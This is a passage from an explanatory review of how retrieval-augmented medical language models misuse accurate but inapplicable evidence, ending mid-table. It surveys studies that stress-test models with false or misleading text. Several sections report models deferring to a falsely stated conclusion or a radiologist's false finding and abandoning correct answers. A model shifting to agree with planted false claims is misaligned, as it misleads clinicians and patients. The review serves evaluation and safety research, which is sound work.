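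Part of the apparent failure comes from disputed evidence. In the 41 cases where a second database confirmed the resistance, four of the models endorsed the drug at most 2.4% of the time.

None of these questions came with a retrieved passage, but Ashrafi and Daneshjou then added one. With the correct database entry in the prompt, the seven models still endorsed the drug in 6.1% to 23.1% of cases, though usually only as something to consider. They also tried a database statement about a mutation in the same gene that makes tumours sensitive to a drug. This is true but inapplicable text, and so the nearest of their tests to a context error. Its effect varied by model:

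| Model | Endorsed the drug, no passage | With the inapplicable passage | With the correct passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.6% | 52.6% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4o | 54.2% | 44.6% | 17.6% |
| o4-mini | 21.8% | 11.2% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.5% | 4.5% | 6.1% |

Only Claude Haiku 4.5's answers shifted toward the inapplicable passage. The other three models gave more cautious answers, perhaps because a passage about one mutation made them focus more on the patient's own mutation. So in this test, text in the prompt didn't simply override everything else.

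### A diagnosis that comes first

In the septic shock example, one Llama version began with the wrong diagnosis and then quoted literature that matched it. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of supplying a diagnosis early. The study used 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 configurations of eight models. Each model analysed a case alone, then again with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses. Both times, it had instructions to do its own analysis.

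When the clinician's list omitted the true diagnosis, the models' own lists included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average. A list that contained the diagnosis raised the figure by 20.4 points, partly because the models could copy the answer from it. The misleading text was a mistaken opinion, not an accurate source about other patients, but the result shows that a wrong guess in the prompt can lead a model to leave out the right diagnosis.

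Ashrafi and Daneshjou isolated the effect of a stated conclusion more cleanly, and found that it influenced models far more than a reminder to weigh the evidence. They took cases where a model had correctly said that a mutation causes resistance, and told the model that it had concluded the opposite. GPT-4o's endorsement of the drug rose from 60.5% to 95.2%. When they quoted its real conclusion instead, endorsement fell to 0.9%. Telling the models to let the evidence for the specific mutation guide the answer, without stating a conclusion, changed endorsement by less than one percentage point on average across the seven models.

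Giving a model a conclusion can also change how it describes the patient. On one image, Claude Opus 5 first wrote that both halves of the diaphragm had a normal dome shape. After Roy and colleagues added the radiologist's false finding, the model agreed with it and reported that the dome had disappeared.

In all these tests, the conclusion came from outside the model. A model that starts with its own guess may behave the same way, because it reads its earlier words as part of the text it is continuing, but these tests don't show that. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) provides partial evidence from cases that reveal accurate findings one at a time. The researchers took the cases where a model had submitted a wrong diagnosis too soon and removed that diagnosis from the prompt. Once the models had enough evidence, they ranked the correct diagnosis first in 49.2% to 78.4% of these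 cases, depending on the model. The result therefore shows that models commit to a diagnosis too early, but not that their first guess distorts how they read later evidence.

### Reluctance to answer that nothing fits

A model that has only unsuitable passages should report that none fits the patient. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested a similar situation by removing the correct option from 250 MedQA questions. Five leading models could decline to answer if no option was appropriate, but they still picked a wrong option in 55% to 81% of cases. A prompt that encouraged them to abstain when uncertain lowered the average rate from about 70% to 48%. For four of the five models, accuracy on questions that did have a correct option fell by only about one point.

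This test included no documents, so an instruction to answer from documents can't explain the reluctance. The models in *MisleadQA* also had no instructions on how to use the texts, and true but inapplicable text still misled them. An instruction to base the answer entirely on the retrieved documents, such as Bal and Puhan's, could plausibly make the problem worse, but none of these experiments compared such an instruction with a neutral one.

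The opposite instruction, to use only applicable text and otherwise abstain, has a clearer effect. When Wang, Chu and colleagues gave models this instruction, inapplicable text misled them about half as often. But the instruction made the models more cautious without making them much better at judging which text applies. Most of the change came from models declining to answer, and they also gave fewer correct answers when the prompt included the applicable text.

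### Weaker and stronger models

More capable models are less prone to this problem in some cases but not others, depending on what misleads them. The table compares an older or smaller model with a newer or larger one in five situations.

| Situation | Weaker or older model | Stronger or newer model |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician's list omits the true diagnosis (Lopez and colleagues) | GPT-4o: includes it 29.8 points less often | Gemini 3 Pro: almost no change |
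| The prompt misstates the model's own conclusion (Ashrafi and Daneshjou) | GPT-4o: endorses 95.2% of resisted drugs | Claude Opus 5: 17.6% |
| A tool returns a false finding (Roy and colleagues) | Claude Haiku 4.5: abandons 15 of 18 correct answers | Claude Opus 5: 1 of 13 |
| A radiologist's false finding (Roy and colleagues) | Claude Haiku 4.5: 16 of 18 | Claude Opus 5: 10 of 13 |
| One false sentence supports a wrong option (Zhou and colleagues) | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: abandons 37.5% of correct answers | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 61.7% to 65.0% |

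Stronger models were much harder to mislead in the first three situations. They were still vulnerable to a false statement that seemed authoritative, and in the Gemini family the larger model did worse. The most accurate model also isn't necessarily the most resistant. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy in *MedMisBench* without added text, at 83.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 81.3% but abandoned only 36.1% of its correct answers when a false sentence was added.

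Extra reasoning doesn't reliably help. When GPT-5 was given a clinician's incomplete list, it lost 10.4 points without reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 with it. When the models were given a single false sentence, reasoning helped GPT-5.4 slightly but raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's share of abandoned answers from 37.5% to 54.0%. A model that reasons at length from a false rule can produce a more thorough argument for the wrong answer.

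Stronger models have a clearer advantage when the prompt also contains the correct information. When the prompt included a sentence for every option, the stronger commercial models abandoned fewer than 10% of their correct answers, while open-weight and medical models abandoned up to 52.0%. Retrieved passages often conflict in this way, so stronger models should perform better if the search returns at least one passage that fits the patient.

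There is little evidence on how strong models handle text that is true but inapplicable. *MisleadQA* tested no models with more than 32 billion parameters, and the experiment with inapplicable cancer passages covered only one narrow type of question. GPT-5.4's loss on the JAMA cases shows that poor retrieval can hurt stronger models too, but context errors may account for only part of that loss.

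## How can the error be measured when every citation is accurate, and how often is it found?

Good evidence on context errors is scarce, partly because most tests check only whether the answer matches the retrieved passage. Detecting a context error requires checking whether that passage applies to the patient.

### How a wrong answer gets a perfect faithfulness score

Suppose a system answers the question about the man who is vomiting blood with the letter A, for systemic vascular resistance (SVR). It adds four claims, each citing an accurate passage on septic shock:

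1. In septic shock, inflammation releases nitric oxide.
2. Nitric oxide relaxes the vessel walls.
3. This lowers SVR.
4. Cardiac output is normal or high.

The passage supports all four claims, so the faithfulness score is 4/4 = 1. But the choice of A depends on an unstated fifth claim, that this patient has septic shock. The passage can't support this claim, so if a grader adds it, the score falls to 4/5 = 0.8.

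Adding the unstated claim still doesn't separate wrong answers from right ones. A correct answer with four well-supported claims about blood loss also depends on an unstated diagnosis, that the man has hypovolaemic shock, and nothing in the literature supports that either. The evidence for it is in the question. A grader therefore needs both the passages and the question:

| Answer | Stated claims only | With the unstated diagnosis, judged by the passages | With the unstated diagnosis, judged by the passages and the question |
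|---|---|---|---|
| Septic shock (wrong) | 4/4 = 1 | 4/5 = 0.8 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| Blood loss (right) | 4/4 = 1 | 4/5 = 0.8 | 5/5 = 1 |

The two answers differ only in the last column. To fill it in, the grader has to work out the diagnosis from the vignette, which is the step the answering model got wrong.

Even then, the penalty is small and shrinks as the answer gets longer, because the score gives every claim equal weight, including the one the conclusion depends on. With 19 supported claims and the same unstated diagnosis, the wrong answer would score 19/20 = 0.95. A developer with a pass mark of 0.9 would reject the short version and accept the long one, although both contain the same mistake.

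Some newer grading instructions do mention the patient. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a test of how well models back up clinical claims with verbatim quotations, gives the grading model the question but labels it "CONTEXT, NEVER EVIDENCE". The grader must not mark a claim down for a condition that the question already provides. This is reasonable when the condition is implicit in a guideline's wording. But if the question concerns a pregnant woman, the answer recommends a drug for her, and the quotation recommends it for adults in general, the grader could treat the pregnancy as given and accept the claim.

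The criteria in the *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* come closer to checking applicability. They require an answer to preserve the subjects and conditions of its evidence, and they allow it to reject evidence from a different population. They also tell the grader not to invent missing reasoning. This rule may keep the grader from penalising answers for arguments they never made, but it would probably also stop the grader from supplying an unstated diagnosis. An answer that says "this patient has septic shock" would then be easier to catch than one that leaves the diagnosis out.

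Most published evaluations don't check whether the retrieved text supports the answers. Of the 157 health care studies in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, 41 (26.1%) did. Only 22 (14%) checked support for individual claims, sentences or citations, and 12 (7.6%) checked whether the cited sources were correct. The review has no category for applicability, so it can't show how many studies checked whether the evidence applied to the patient.

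### Correct answers without evidence, and good sources for the wrong question

A system can also score well because the model already knew the answer. Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang (2026), in *RAG-X*, separate this kind of success from answers that rest on evidence. For each question, they check whether any retrieved passage contains the correct answer and whether the model's response keeps to the passages. Their main example is a set of 59 questions on US guidelines for preventive care, answered by Llama-3.1-8B with three passages per question. Converted from percentages to numbers of questions, the results were:

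| | Response keeps to the passages | Response departs from the passages |
|---|---|---|
| **A passage contains the correct answer** | Effective use: 29 | Information blindness: 5 |
| **No passage contains it** | Lucky guess: 20 | Correct rejection: 5 |

The system answered 42 questions correctly (71%), but the search found the correct answer for only 34 (57.6%). Sivakumar and colleagues describe the difference of eight questions, about 14% of the set, as the gap between apparent and grounded success. At least eight correct answers therefore had no supporting passage, and the number is higher if the model got any of the 34 wrong.

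The name "lucky guess" is misleading because the researchers sort responses by how closely they keep to the passages, not by whether they are correct. The two quadrants in the left column contain 49 responses that kept to the passages, but only 42 answers in the whole set were correct, so at least seven of the 49 were scored as wrong. Such responses would include context errors, misreadings and perhaps some correct answers that the automatic scoring failed to recognise.

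RAG-X could classify the septic shock answer as either a lucky guess or effective use. It would be a lucky guess if the search returned only text that didn't contain the correct answer. But RAG-X looks for the correct answer by matching words or meaning, so any retrieved passage with the phrase "carotid baroreceptor firing" could count as containing it. The same wrong answer would then be classified as effective use, the only quadrant that Sivakumar and colleagues treat as truly grounded.

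Rating source quality doesn't solve the problem either. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined 761,495 citations from ten models with web search, which answered questions from 28 online communities on subjects from medicine to programming. They found that 30.6% of the citations distorted their source and 27.1% came from an unsuitable type of source, such as a personal blog cited on a medical question. In 5.1% of cases, the source's purpose didn't suit the question.

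If the three kinds of failure were independent, all three would occur together in 0.306 × 0.271 × 0.051 ≈ 0.42% of citations, which matches the observed rate. Checking a citation for one kind of failure therefore gives little information about the others. An official sepsis guideline, quoted correctly for a bleeding patient, would probably pass all three checks, because it is informative, authoritative and faithfully reported.

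### Evidence about the wrong drug

The most direct measurement of a context error so far concerns errors of entity. Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), in *Deceptive Grounding*, looked for answers that present clinical evidence about one drug as if it were about the drug in the question, which they call "deceptive grounding". Such an answer can pass checks for faithfulness, invented content and real citations, because each claim comes from a real document. For example, the sentence "the drug reduced deaths by a fifth" doesn't name the drug, so a grader could find it supported by a trial of any drug with that result.

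Besides context errors, the rates below may include misreadings, such as an answer that wrongly says a trial of drug Y tested drug X.

In a controlled test of 13 models, the rate of deceptive grounding under the hardest conditions ranged from 8% to 87%, so the choice of model matters a great deal. Models with extra medical or biomedical training reached up to 86.7%, and Caruzzo and colleagues conclude that specialisation makes the problem worse. The researchers designed these conditions to provoke the error, so the rates don't predict how often it occurs in ordinary use.

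The researchers also removed the entity-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents. The models then stopped misattributing evidence from other drugs, but all the remaining failures were confabulations, in which the models made things up. A fair test has to count both errors, because a developer who removes unsuitable passages and counts only misattributed evidence could report complete success while the system invents evidence.

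Caruzzo and colleagues measured the error in ordinary use by testing a deployed system on 740 pairs of a drug and a disease. The system presented evidence about the wrong drug at a rate of 7.8% overall and 13.6% for recently approved drugs. If each pair produced one answer, about 58 of the 740 answers contained this error. If the pairs are also treated as a random sample, the underlying rate is probably between 6% and 10%.

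The error affected about one in seven answers about recently approved drugs, where retrieval should help most. The likely reason is that little has been published about a new drug, so the search returns studies of older, related drugs, and the model has too little information about the new one to detect the mismatch.

### What an entity check would catch

Caruzzo and colleagues also tested a check of whether the cited evidence applies to the drug in the question. Of the answers the check flagged, 97.0% had the error (precision), and it caught 98.7% of all the answers with the error (recall). The researchers compared the check with human judgements and adjusted the figures for how they had sampled the answers.

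Applied to the 740 answers, these figures give:

- **Answers with the error:** 0.078 × 740 ≈ 58
- **Errors caught:** 0.987 × 58 ≈ 57, leaving about one undetected
- **Answers flagged:** 57 / 0.97 ≈ 59, of which about two are false alarms

A reviewer would therefore have to read 59 answers instead of 740 and would find nearly every case. However, precision depends on how common the error is in the answers being checked. If the 97.0% came from a collection in which half the answers had the error, the check would have wrongly flagged about 3% of the sound answers. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 21 of the 682 sound answers here, and precision would fall to about 73%. The check would still be useful, since the reviewer would read 78 answers instead of 740 to find 57 errors.

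Caruzzo and colleagues report that no existing evaluation framework includes such a check. The check works when the question names a drug to compare with the one in the evidence. The question about the bleeding man names no disease, so an entity check would have nothing to compare with "septic shock" until someone diagnosed him. It also wouldn't detect a trial of the right drug in the wrong patients.

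### How often the scope of a passage matches

Huang and colleagues looked at scope as well as entity. They studied systems that check medical answers by breaking them into claims and searching for passages about each one. For each of four search methods, a language model labelled 200 retrieved passages on five qualities:

- **Entity:** whether the passage is about the same drug or disease as the claim
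- **Scope:** whether it covers the same patients and conditions
- **Trustworthiness:** whether it comes from a reliable source
- **Polarity:** whether it affirms or contradicts the claim, and doesn't just mention the topic
- **Chunking:** whether the fragment is complete enough to understand

Five people independently labelled 50 of the passages, and their labels agreed closely with the model's. The table gives the percentage of passages in each category. Two of the methods combine rankings from several retrievers, and Qwen3 is a general embedding model with no special medical training.

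| | MedCPT | MedCPT and BM25 | Four retrievers combined | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity matches directly | 36.5 | 39.5 | 53 | 56.5 |
| Scope matches exactly | 7.5 | 9 | 13.5 | 27 |
| Scope too broad or too narrow | 57.5 | 62 | 71.5 | 56 |
| Scope not applicable (irrelevant passage) | 35 | 29 | 15 | 17 |
| Good on all five qualities | 2 | 6 | 11 | 14.5 |

Of the 200 passages the best method returned, only 29 (14.5%) were good on all five qualities. For MedCPT, only four out of 200 were. Kim and colleagues' experts rated 21.8% of passages relevant, but they judged only whether a passage supported a required fact.

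A direct match on entity was much more common than an exact match on scope. With Qwen3, 113 of the 200 passages were about exactly the right drug or disease, but only 54 had exactly the right scope. At least 59 passages, more than half of the 113, would therefore pass a check on entity alone without having exactly the right scope.

These are opportunities for context errors rather than confirmed errors, because not every mismatch in scope matters and the labels don't record whether a model misused the passage. Chunking faults appeared in at most 9% of passages, but a grader may not notice a missing heading if the fragment makes sense without it.

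A more basic limit is that the labels compare each passage with a claim, not with a patient. A passage on SVR in septic shock perfectly matches the claim that SVR falls in septic shock, on both entity and scope. The answer can then apply that passage to a bleeding patient without lowering any of the five ratings.

### Checking claims against the literature

Huang and colleagues also tested whether such systems find the same errors as clinicians, using MedExpert, a collection of 540 questions and answers on mental health and pregnancy care in which clinicians had marked false statements. Five clinicians then rechecked 225 sentences marked as wrong. They confirmed 86 as factual errors and reclassified the other 139 as factually correct, although some of those had omissions.

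Given passages from Qwen3, GPT-5.4 identified 22 of the 86 errors, a recall of 25.6% (95% confidence interval 17.5% to 35.7%). It also wrongly flagged 17 correct sentences. GPT-5.4 had the soundest reasoning of the six models, with no faults in 89% of its explanations. Mistral Small 3, an older and smaller model, found 30 errors, but only 64% of its explanations had no faults. Huang and colleagues attribute its higher recall mostly to lucky guesses.

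A stricter rule, which also counts a sentence as wrong if GPT-5.4 called any of its claims unsupported or disputed, catches 48 of the 86 errors but flags 54 of the 139 correct sentences. GPT-5.4 found the same number of errors at its highest reasoning setting as at its lowest, though it used eight times as many reasoning tokens. Searching the web instead of the fixed collection lowered recall to between 15.1% and 17.4%.

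One example shows how more sources can make fact-checking less accurate. An answer described dizziness on standing as "also known as orthostatic hypotension". Orthostatic hypotension is a measured drop in blood pressure that may or may not cause dizziness. Passages from the fixed collection gave this definition, and GPT-5.4 correctly rejected the claim. Web search returned a hospital's page that used the two terms interchangeably, and GPT-5.4 accepted the claim.

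The 25.6% may be too high. The five clinicians could read all six models' verdicts and reasoning while they rechecked the sentences, which may have brought their judgements closer to the models'. On the full collection with its original labels, GPT-5.4 found only 17.0% of the errors.

The recall figure covers all kinds of factual errors, so it isn't a detection rate for context errors. That rate could well be lower, because the literature supports the claims in a context error.

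### Experts disagree about applicability

Human judgement is the usual standard for testing automatic checks, but physicians agree less about applying evidence than about identifying it. Zhao and colleagues had three physicians grade the same responses to cases based on laboratory reports. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Each physician's kappa against the other physicians' judgements was between 0.64 and 0.81 on whether a response stated the right rule and source, and between 0.48 and 0.69 on whether it applied the evidence correctly.

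Their automatic grader had a similar problem, with a kappa of 0.861 overall but 0.697 for applying evidence. Zhao and colleagues warn against concluding that the grader is better than the physicians at this step, because the judgements are ambiguous.

This disagreement limits how precisely anyone can measure context errors. If two qualified graders often disagree about whether a passage applies, a difference of a few percentage points between systems may reflect who did the grading. In the 2026 review, only 26 of the 94 studies that used human graders reported how well the graders agreed, so readers of the other 68 have no way to judge this.

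Zhao and colleagues reduced the problem by checking applicability before they tested any models. A program compared each scoring criterion with its source and could flag an "applicability mismatch". Physicians then reviewed the finding and revised the criterion if necessary. Experts therefore made the hardest judgement while preparing the test, when they had time to discuss it.

### A test with two patients and one passage

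An experimenter can avoid much of the ambiguity by writing two cases in which the same passage clearly applies to one patient but not the other. For example, two patients have the same age, blood pressure and pulse, and neither has liver disease. One has pneumonia and typical septic shock, and the other is bleeding from a stomach ulcer. A model is given the same accurate passage on low SVR in septic shock with each case and must say whether the patient's SVR is higher or lower than normal. The right answer is "lower" for the septic patient and "higher" for the bleeding one.

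The model must also answer both questions without the passage, many times each. Suppose the percentages of correct answers were as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Patient | No passage | Septic shock passage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septic | 70 | 90 | +20 |
| Bleeding | 70 | 45 | −25 |

The model is wrong about the bleeding patient 55% of the time with the passage and 30% of the time without it, so the passage accounts for only 25 percentage points of the error. The test also needs the septic patient, because a model that ignored every passage would show no change in either row. It would avoid context errors but gain nothing from retrieval. The best result would be higher accuracy for the septic patient and no loss of accuracy for the bleeding one.

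The test can detect a misapplied passage even when the faithfulness score is perfect for both patients. Removing the words "septic shock" from the passage would show how much a lost heading matters, and adding a passage on blood loss would test whether the model picks the right one. Adding an unrelated passage of the same length instead would show whether extra text alone lowers accuracy.

The same design can test for other types of context error. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) includes a question about the first dose of heparin, a blood thinner. Changing the patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg changes the correct dose from 1,500 to 3,000 units. If both versions came with a passage giving the dose for a 50 kg patient, the pair would test for errors of dose basis. In the original study, the model proposed the change itself and then answered the new question.

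### Has anyone run the paired test?

No published study appears to have run exactly this test, but several have covered parts of it. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) changed the patient but supplied no passages. It contains 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. The second case in each pair keeps most of the first patient's story but replaces the findings that distinguish the disease from a closely competing diagnosis, so the correct diagnosis changes. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs and judged 96.1% of them valid.

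The researchers counted how often a model that had solved the first case gave the same diagnosis for the second, where that diagnosis was wrong. The 15 language models they tested without extra reasoning systems did this at rates between 37% and 66%. When GPT-5 solved the first case, it also solved the second 29% of the time, repeated the first diagnosis 52% of the time and gave a different wrong answer 19% of the time.

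These rates come from deliberately difficult cases and from models released by 2025, so they don't show how often current models would miss an obvious bleed. GPT-5 solved only 54.3% of the first cases, so a version of the test with retrieval would need to subtract those failures before attributing errors to the retrieved passages.

*Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering* (Parekh, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) presents CondMedQA, a collection of 100 questions, each with two Wikipedia articles and a patient condition that changes the usual answer. For example, the usual scan for suspected appendicitis is CT, but for a child it is ultrasound. The collection also records the usual answer, so a tester could ask each question with and without the condition.

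In CondMedQA, the question names the condition and the documents contain both the general rule and the exception, so the model has to combine two applicable pieces of information. In the paired test, the model has to recognise that its only passage doesn't apply, using a diagnosis it may have to make itself.

The questions also need more checking. When three annotators with medical expertise reviewed 30 of them, all three agreed on whether the answer was accurate for only two-thirds. One printed example asks which antidepressant is contraindicated in patients with bulimia. It gives bupropion as the answer, and sertraline as the answer if bulimia is removed from the question. But the question then contains nothing that would make sertraline contraindicated, so it no longer makes sense.

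Other experiments kept the question fixed and changed the text. *MisleadQA* did this with general knowledge, and Ashrafi and Daneshjou did so with cancer mutations, but neither tested the same passage on a patient it fits and a patient it doesn't. Combining the case pairs from *MedEinst* with one accurate passage per pair would come close to that test, and most of the material already exists.

Asking the model which passages it relied on would be a useful addition. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how models weigh evidence from the same trial, requires the model to assess every item and list those it used and those it ignored. Such a list could distinguish models that accept an unsuitable passage from models that reject it but still answer wrongly. However, it would record only what the model reports, and in *MisleadQA* inapplicable text sometimes misled models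 that had correctly identified the mismatch.

### Which errors each measure can detect

The table applies these measures to the types of error described earlier.

| Measure | Can detect | Cannot reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness score | Confabulations and many misreadings | Context errors of any type, if the answer reports the passage correctly |
| RAG-X quadrants | Correct answers without supporting evidence | A context error when some other passage contains the correct answer |
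| Rating of source type | Blogs or advertising cited for medical advice | A good guideline for a different condition |
| Entity check | Evidence about the wrong drug | The right drug in the wrong patients, stage or dose; a disease the question doesn't name |
| Scope labels | Passages broader or narrower than the claim | A passage that fits the claim when the claim doesn't fit the patient |
| Claims checked against the literature | Statements that published evidence contradicts | True statements about another condition |
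| Paired-patient test | Any type of context error for which experts can write a clear pair | Errors in individual answers to new questions |

The paired test and RAG-X need questions with known answers, so developers can use them to compare systems before release but not to check an answer for a real patient. The other measures can run on new questions, but of these, only the entity check directly targets a type of context error. Errors of cause are harder to check automatically because the checker must diagnose the patient before deciding whether the passage applies.

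## Which training methods and answer-time checks reduce context errors?

Developers can train a model to handle retrieved passages better or add checks that run while it answers. Training has raised accuracy on exam questions considerably, but the studies did not count context errors, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from avoiding them. Checks can target context errors more directly, but many of them also reject sound passages and correct answers.

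### RAFT: training a model to quote useful documents

Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *RAFT*, liken ordinary retrieval to sitting an open-book exam without having studied. Their method, retrieval-augmented fine-tuning, lets the model practise with the book open. The developer builds the training examples as follows:

1. Take a question and the "golden" document that contains its answer.
2. Add distractors, which are documents that don't help with the question. Zhang and colleagues used four.
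3. In a fixed share of the examples, leave out the golden document so that only distractors remain.
4. Have a stronger model write a reasoned answer that quotes the useful sentences word for word.
5. Train the smaller model to write that answer from the question and the documents.

The best share of training examples with a golden document, meaning one that contains the answer, ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the question set. Because the model must produce the correct answer even when the golden document is missing, it learns to answer from memory when no document helps, and it is never trained to reply that none of them fits.

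How well training with distractors prevents context errors probably depends on how closely the distractors resemble the relevant text. In one published example, the question asks where a hotel company has its head office, and a distractor describes an unrelated hotel in Jakarta. For a question about a bleeding patient, text on septic shock is a much harder distractor because it closely resembles text on blood loss. A model trained only on easy distractors may learn to recognise text on the wrong topic without learning to recognise text that applies to a different patient.

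In the original study, RAFT's gain over ordinary fine-tuning with retrieval was modest on medical questions. On PubMedQA, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters scored 58.8% with retrieval alone, 71.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and retrieval, and 73.3% with RAFT. Without the written reasoning, RAFT scored 68.3%, so practice with distractors was not enough by itself to beat ordinary fine-tuning on these questions.

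### RARE: training on reasoning with the passages in view

Wang and colleagues designed RARE to spend less of the training on memorising facts. For each training question, a search retrieves documents from a large medical collection. A teacher model, QwQ-32B, uses the question and documents to write a step-by-step solution, with up to eight attempts. For MedQA, the researchers kept only solutions that reached the correct answer. The small model is then trained to produce the teacher's solution when given the same question and documents.

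The loss is the number that training tries to reduce. RARE computes it only on the solution, so the retrieved text influences the model's predictions but the model isn't trained to reproduce it. In simplified form, a solution consists of knowledge *k* followed by reasoning *r*. For a question *x*, ordinary fine-tuning has the loss

*L* = −E[log *p*(*k* | *x*)] − E[log *p*(*r* | *x*, *k*)]

where *p* is the probability that the model assigns and E is the average over the training examples. RARE adds the retrieved text *R* to both terms:

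*L* = −E[log *p*(*k* | *x*, *R*)] − E[log *p*(*r* | *x*, *R*, *k*)]

In the ordinary version of the loss, the knowledge term penalises the model for failing to recall a fact. RARE usually supplies the fact in the prompt, so the term penalises the model for failing to find and use it. Using a supplied fact is easier than recalling one, so the knowledge term shrinks and the reasoning term makes up more of the loss.

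Suppose the model gives a fact a probability of 0.1 from memory and 0.9 with the passage, and gives the next reasoning step a probability of 0.3 in both cases. With natural logarithms, the losses are:

- **Ordinary fine-tuning:** 2.30 for knowledge and 1.20 for reasoning, so reasoning makes up 34% of the total
- **RARE:** 0.11 for knowledge and 1.20 for reasoning, so reasoning makes up 92%

Neither term measures whether a passage applies to the patient. If the teacher cites text about septic shock for a bleeding patient, training rewards the small model for doing the same. Discarding solutions with wrong answers removes some of these examples, but a solution can misuse a passage and still reach the right answer.

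### Accuracy on MedQA

The table gives the percentage of MedQA questions that three small models answered correctly.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 61.4 | 57.5 | 51.8 |
| Fine-tuning, closed-book | 65.1 | 62.2 | 57.6 |
| RAG | 73.5 | 72.7 | 62.8 |
| RAFT | 75.9 | 75.5 | 66.7 |
| Fine-tuning plus RAG | 83.0 | 81.4 | 75.9 |
| RARE | 84.1 | 83.0 | 78.3 |

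RARE's distinctive step, including passages in the training prompt, accounts for little of the improvement. For Llama, retrieval alone added 12.1 points to the closed-book score, and fine-tuning on solutions the teacher had written without passages added another 9.5. Including passages in the training prompt added only 1.1 more.

That last figure is uncertain. Llama scored between 74% and 83% in different runs of fine-tuning plus RAG, and Wang and colleagues compared RARE with the best run, so RARE's usual advantage may be larger. But RARE scored only 80.6% when the teacher had one attempt per question. The 8.2-point lead over RAFT is also hard to interpret because the RAFT version learned from a different teacher, which Wang and colleagues describe as lacking reasoning ability.

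Training with passages seems to matter more when the answer depends on a particular study. On PubMedQA, fine-tuning Llama without passages lowered its score with retrieval from 72.4% to 69.6%, while RARE, which trains with passages, raised it to 75.8%.

Retrieval lowered the MedQA scores of two larger reasoning models from 2025. QwQ-32B fell from 85.7% to 79.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93.2% to 92.8%, a difference small enough to be chance. When both were given passages, the small Llama model trained by RARE outscored its teacher, but the teacher without passages outscored both. GPT-5.4, a newer model, also lost accuracy in the tests by Kim and colleagues.

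None of these scores shows that context errors became rarer, because a correct answer can still cite an unsuitable passage. The most direct evidence is the case of the bleeding patient, in which only the RARE version flagged the text on septic shock as questionable. In a second published case, plain RAG concluded that a patient needed immediate treatment to lower blood glucose, while the RARE version accounted for how well earlier treatment had worked and correctly chose second-line therapy. The researchers selected both cases to illustrate their method.

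### Describing the patient, then matching each passage

A developer who can't retrain the model can have it describe the patient before it reads the passages, then compare each passage with that description. Sun and colleagues' PICO method sets out similar features before the search, but the description can also help the model judge the results.

The order matters because information about someone else can affect how a model reads a case. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2026) added misleading remarks to patient cases. In one case, they told the model that it had recently prescribed a treatment with pancreatitis as an adverse effect. Meditron 3-70B, a medical model, then wrongly named pancreatitis as the main adverse effect in the new case. On average, such remarks lowered the affected models' scores by only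 0.04 to 0.32 points on a five-point scale.

The description of the bleeding patient might be "52-year-old man, vomiting blood, low blood pressure, probable cirrhosis; shock from blood loss". The table shows how a strict matching step would treat four passages with this diagnosis and with a wrong one.

| Passage | Condition it covers | First diagnosis: blood loss | First diagnosis: septic shock |
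|---|---|---|---|
| Vascular resistance falls in hyperdynamic septic shock | Septic shock | Reject | Keep |
| Vascular resistance rises in hypovolaemic shock | Loss of blood or fluid | Keep | Reject |
| Nitric oxide is mainly responsible for vasoplegia | Not stated | Look up the source | Look up the source |
| Advanced cirrhosis widens blood vessels | Cirrhosis without bleeding | Keep with a caution | Keep with a caution |

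Once it has the right diagnosis, the model keeps the passage that rules out low resistance as a typical effect of blood loss. It can then reason that low blood pressure reduces baroreceptor firing and choose C. The nitric oxide passage comes from an article on septic shock, so checking its source leads to its rejection.

After the wrong diagnosis, the same check removes the only passage that contradicts the model. The remaining passages all support low resistance and therefore the wrong answer, A. This is worse than having no check, because the RARE version used such a passage, on blood loss, to correct itself.

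Whether matching helps overall therefore depends on how often the first diagnosis is right. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that matching raises accuracy from 80% to 95% after a right diagnosis and lowers it from 30% to 10% after a wrong one. With *d* as the share of right diagnoses, the check breaks even when

15*d* = 20(1 − *d*)

so *d* = 20/35, or about 57%. A model that diagnoses nine patients in ten correctly would benefit clearly, but one that is right only half the time would do better without the check.

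A safer version would compare passages with the recorded findings instead of a diagnosis. In the printed case, the man is vomiting blood and no infection is mentioned, so passages on blood loss would fit better than passages on septic shock. This check still depends on the model correctly identifying which findings each condition requires, and a patient may have findings that nobody recorded. The model could also retain passages on two possible diagnoses until the findings distinguish between them.

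Some evidence suggests that matching articles to the patient can help, since it added 9.3 points in *META-RAG*. Matching requires a comparison for every passage, and an overly strict comparison would discard evidence from different patients that still applies, such as adult trials that apply to a child. If no passage passes, the model can answer without one instead of refusing, as with Kim and colleagues' filter, but the reader then has no source to check.

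### A second model that reviews the draft

A reviewing model can catch mistakes after an answer is written. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, tested this on replies that a language model had drafted to patients of Stanford Health Care. The reviewing model first decided whether a draft contained an error, then classified any error using a list of 59 codes. In the improved version, it also received up to five similar patient messages, matched by physician, department and specialty, with the replies clinicians had sent.

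One physician checked 100 messages and assigned 102 error codes. The table compares the two reviewers with the physician's judgement.

| | Without past replies | With past replies |
|---|---|---|
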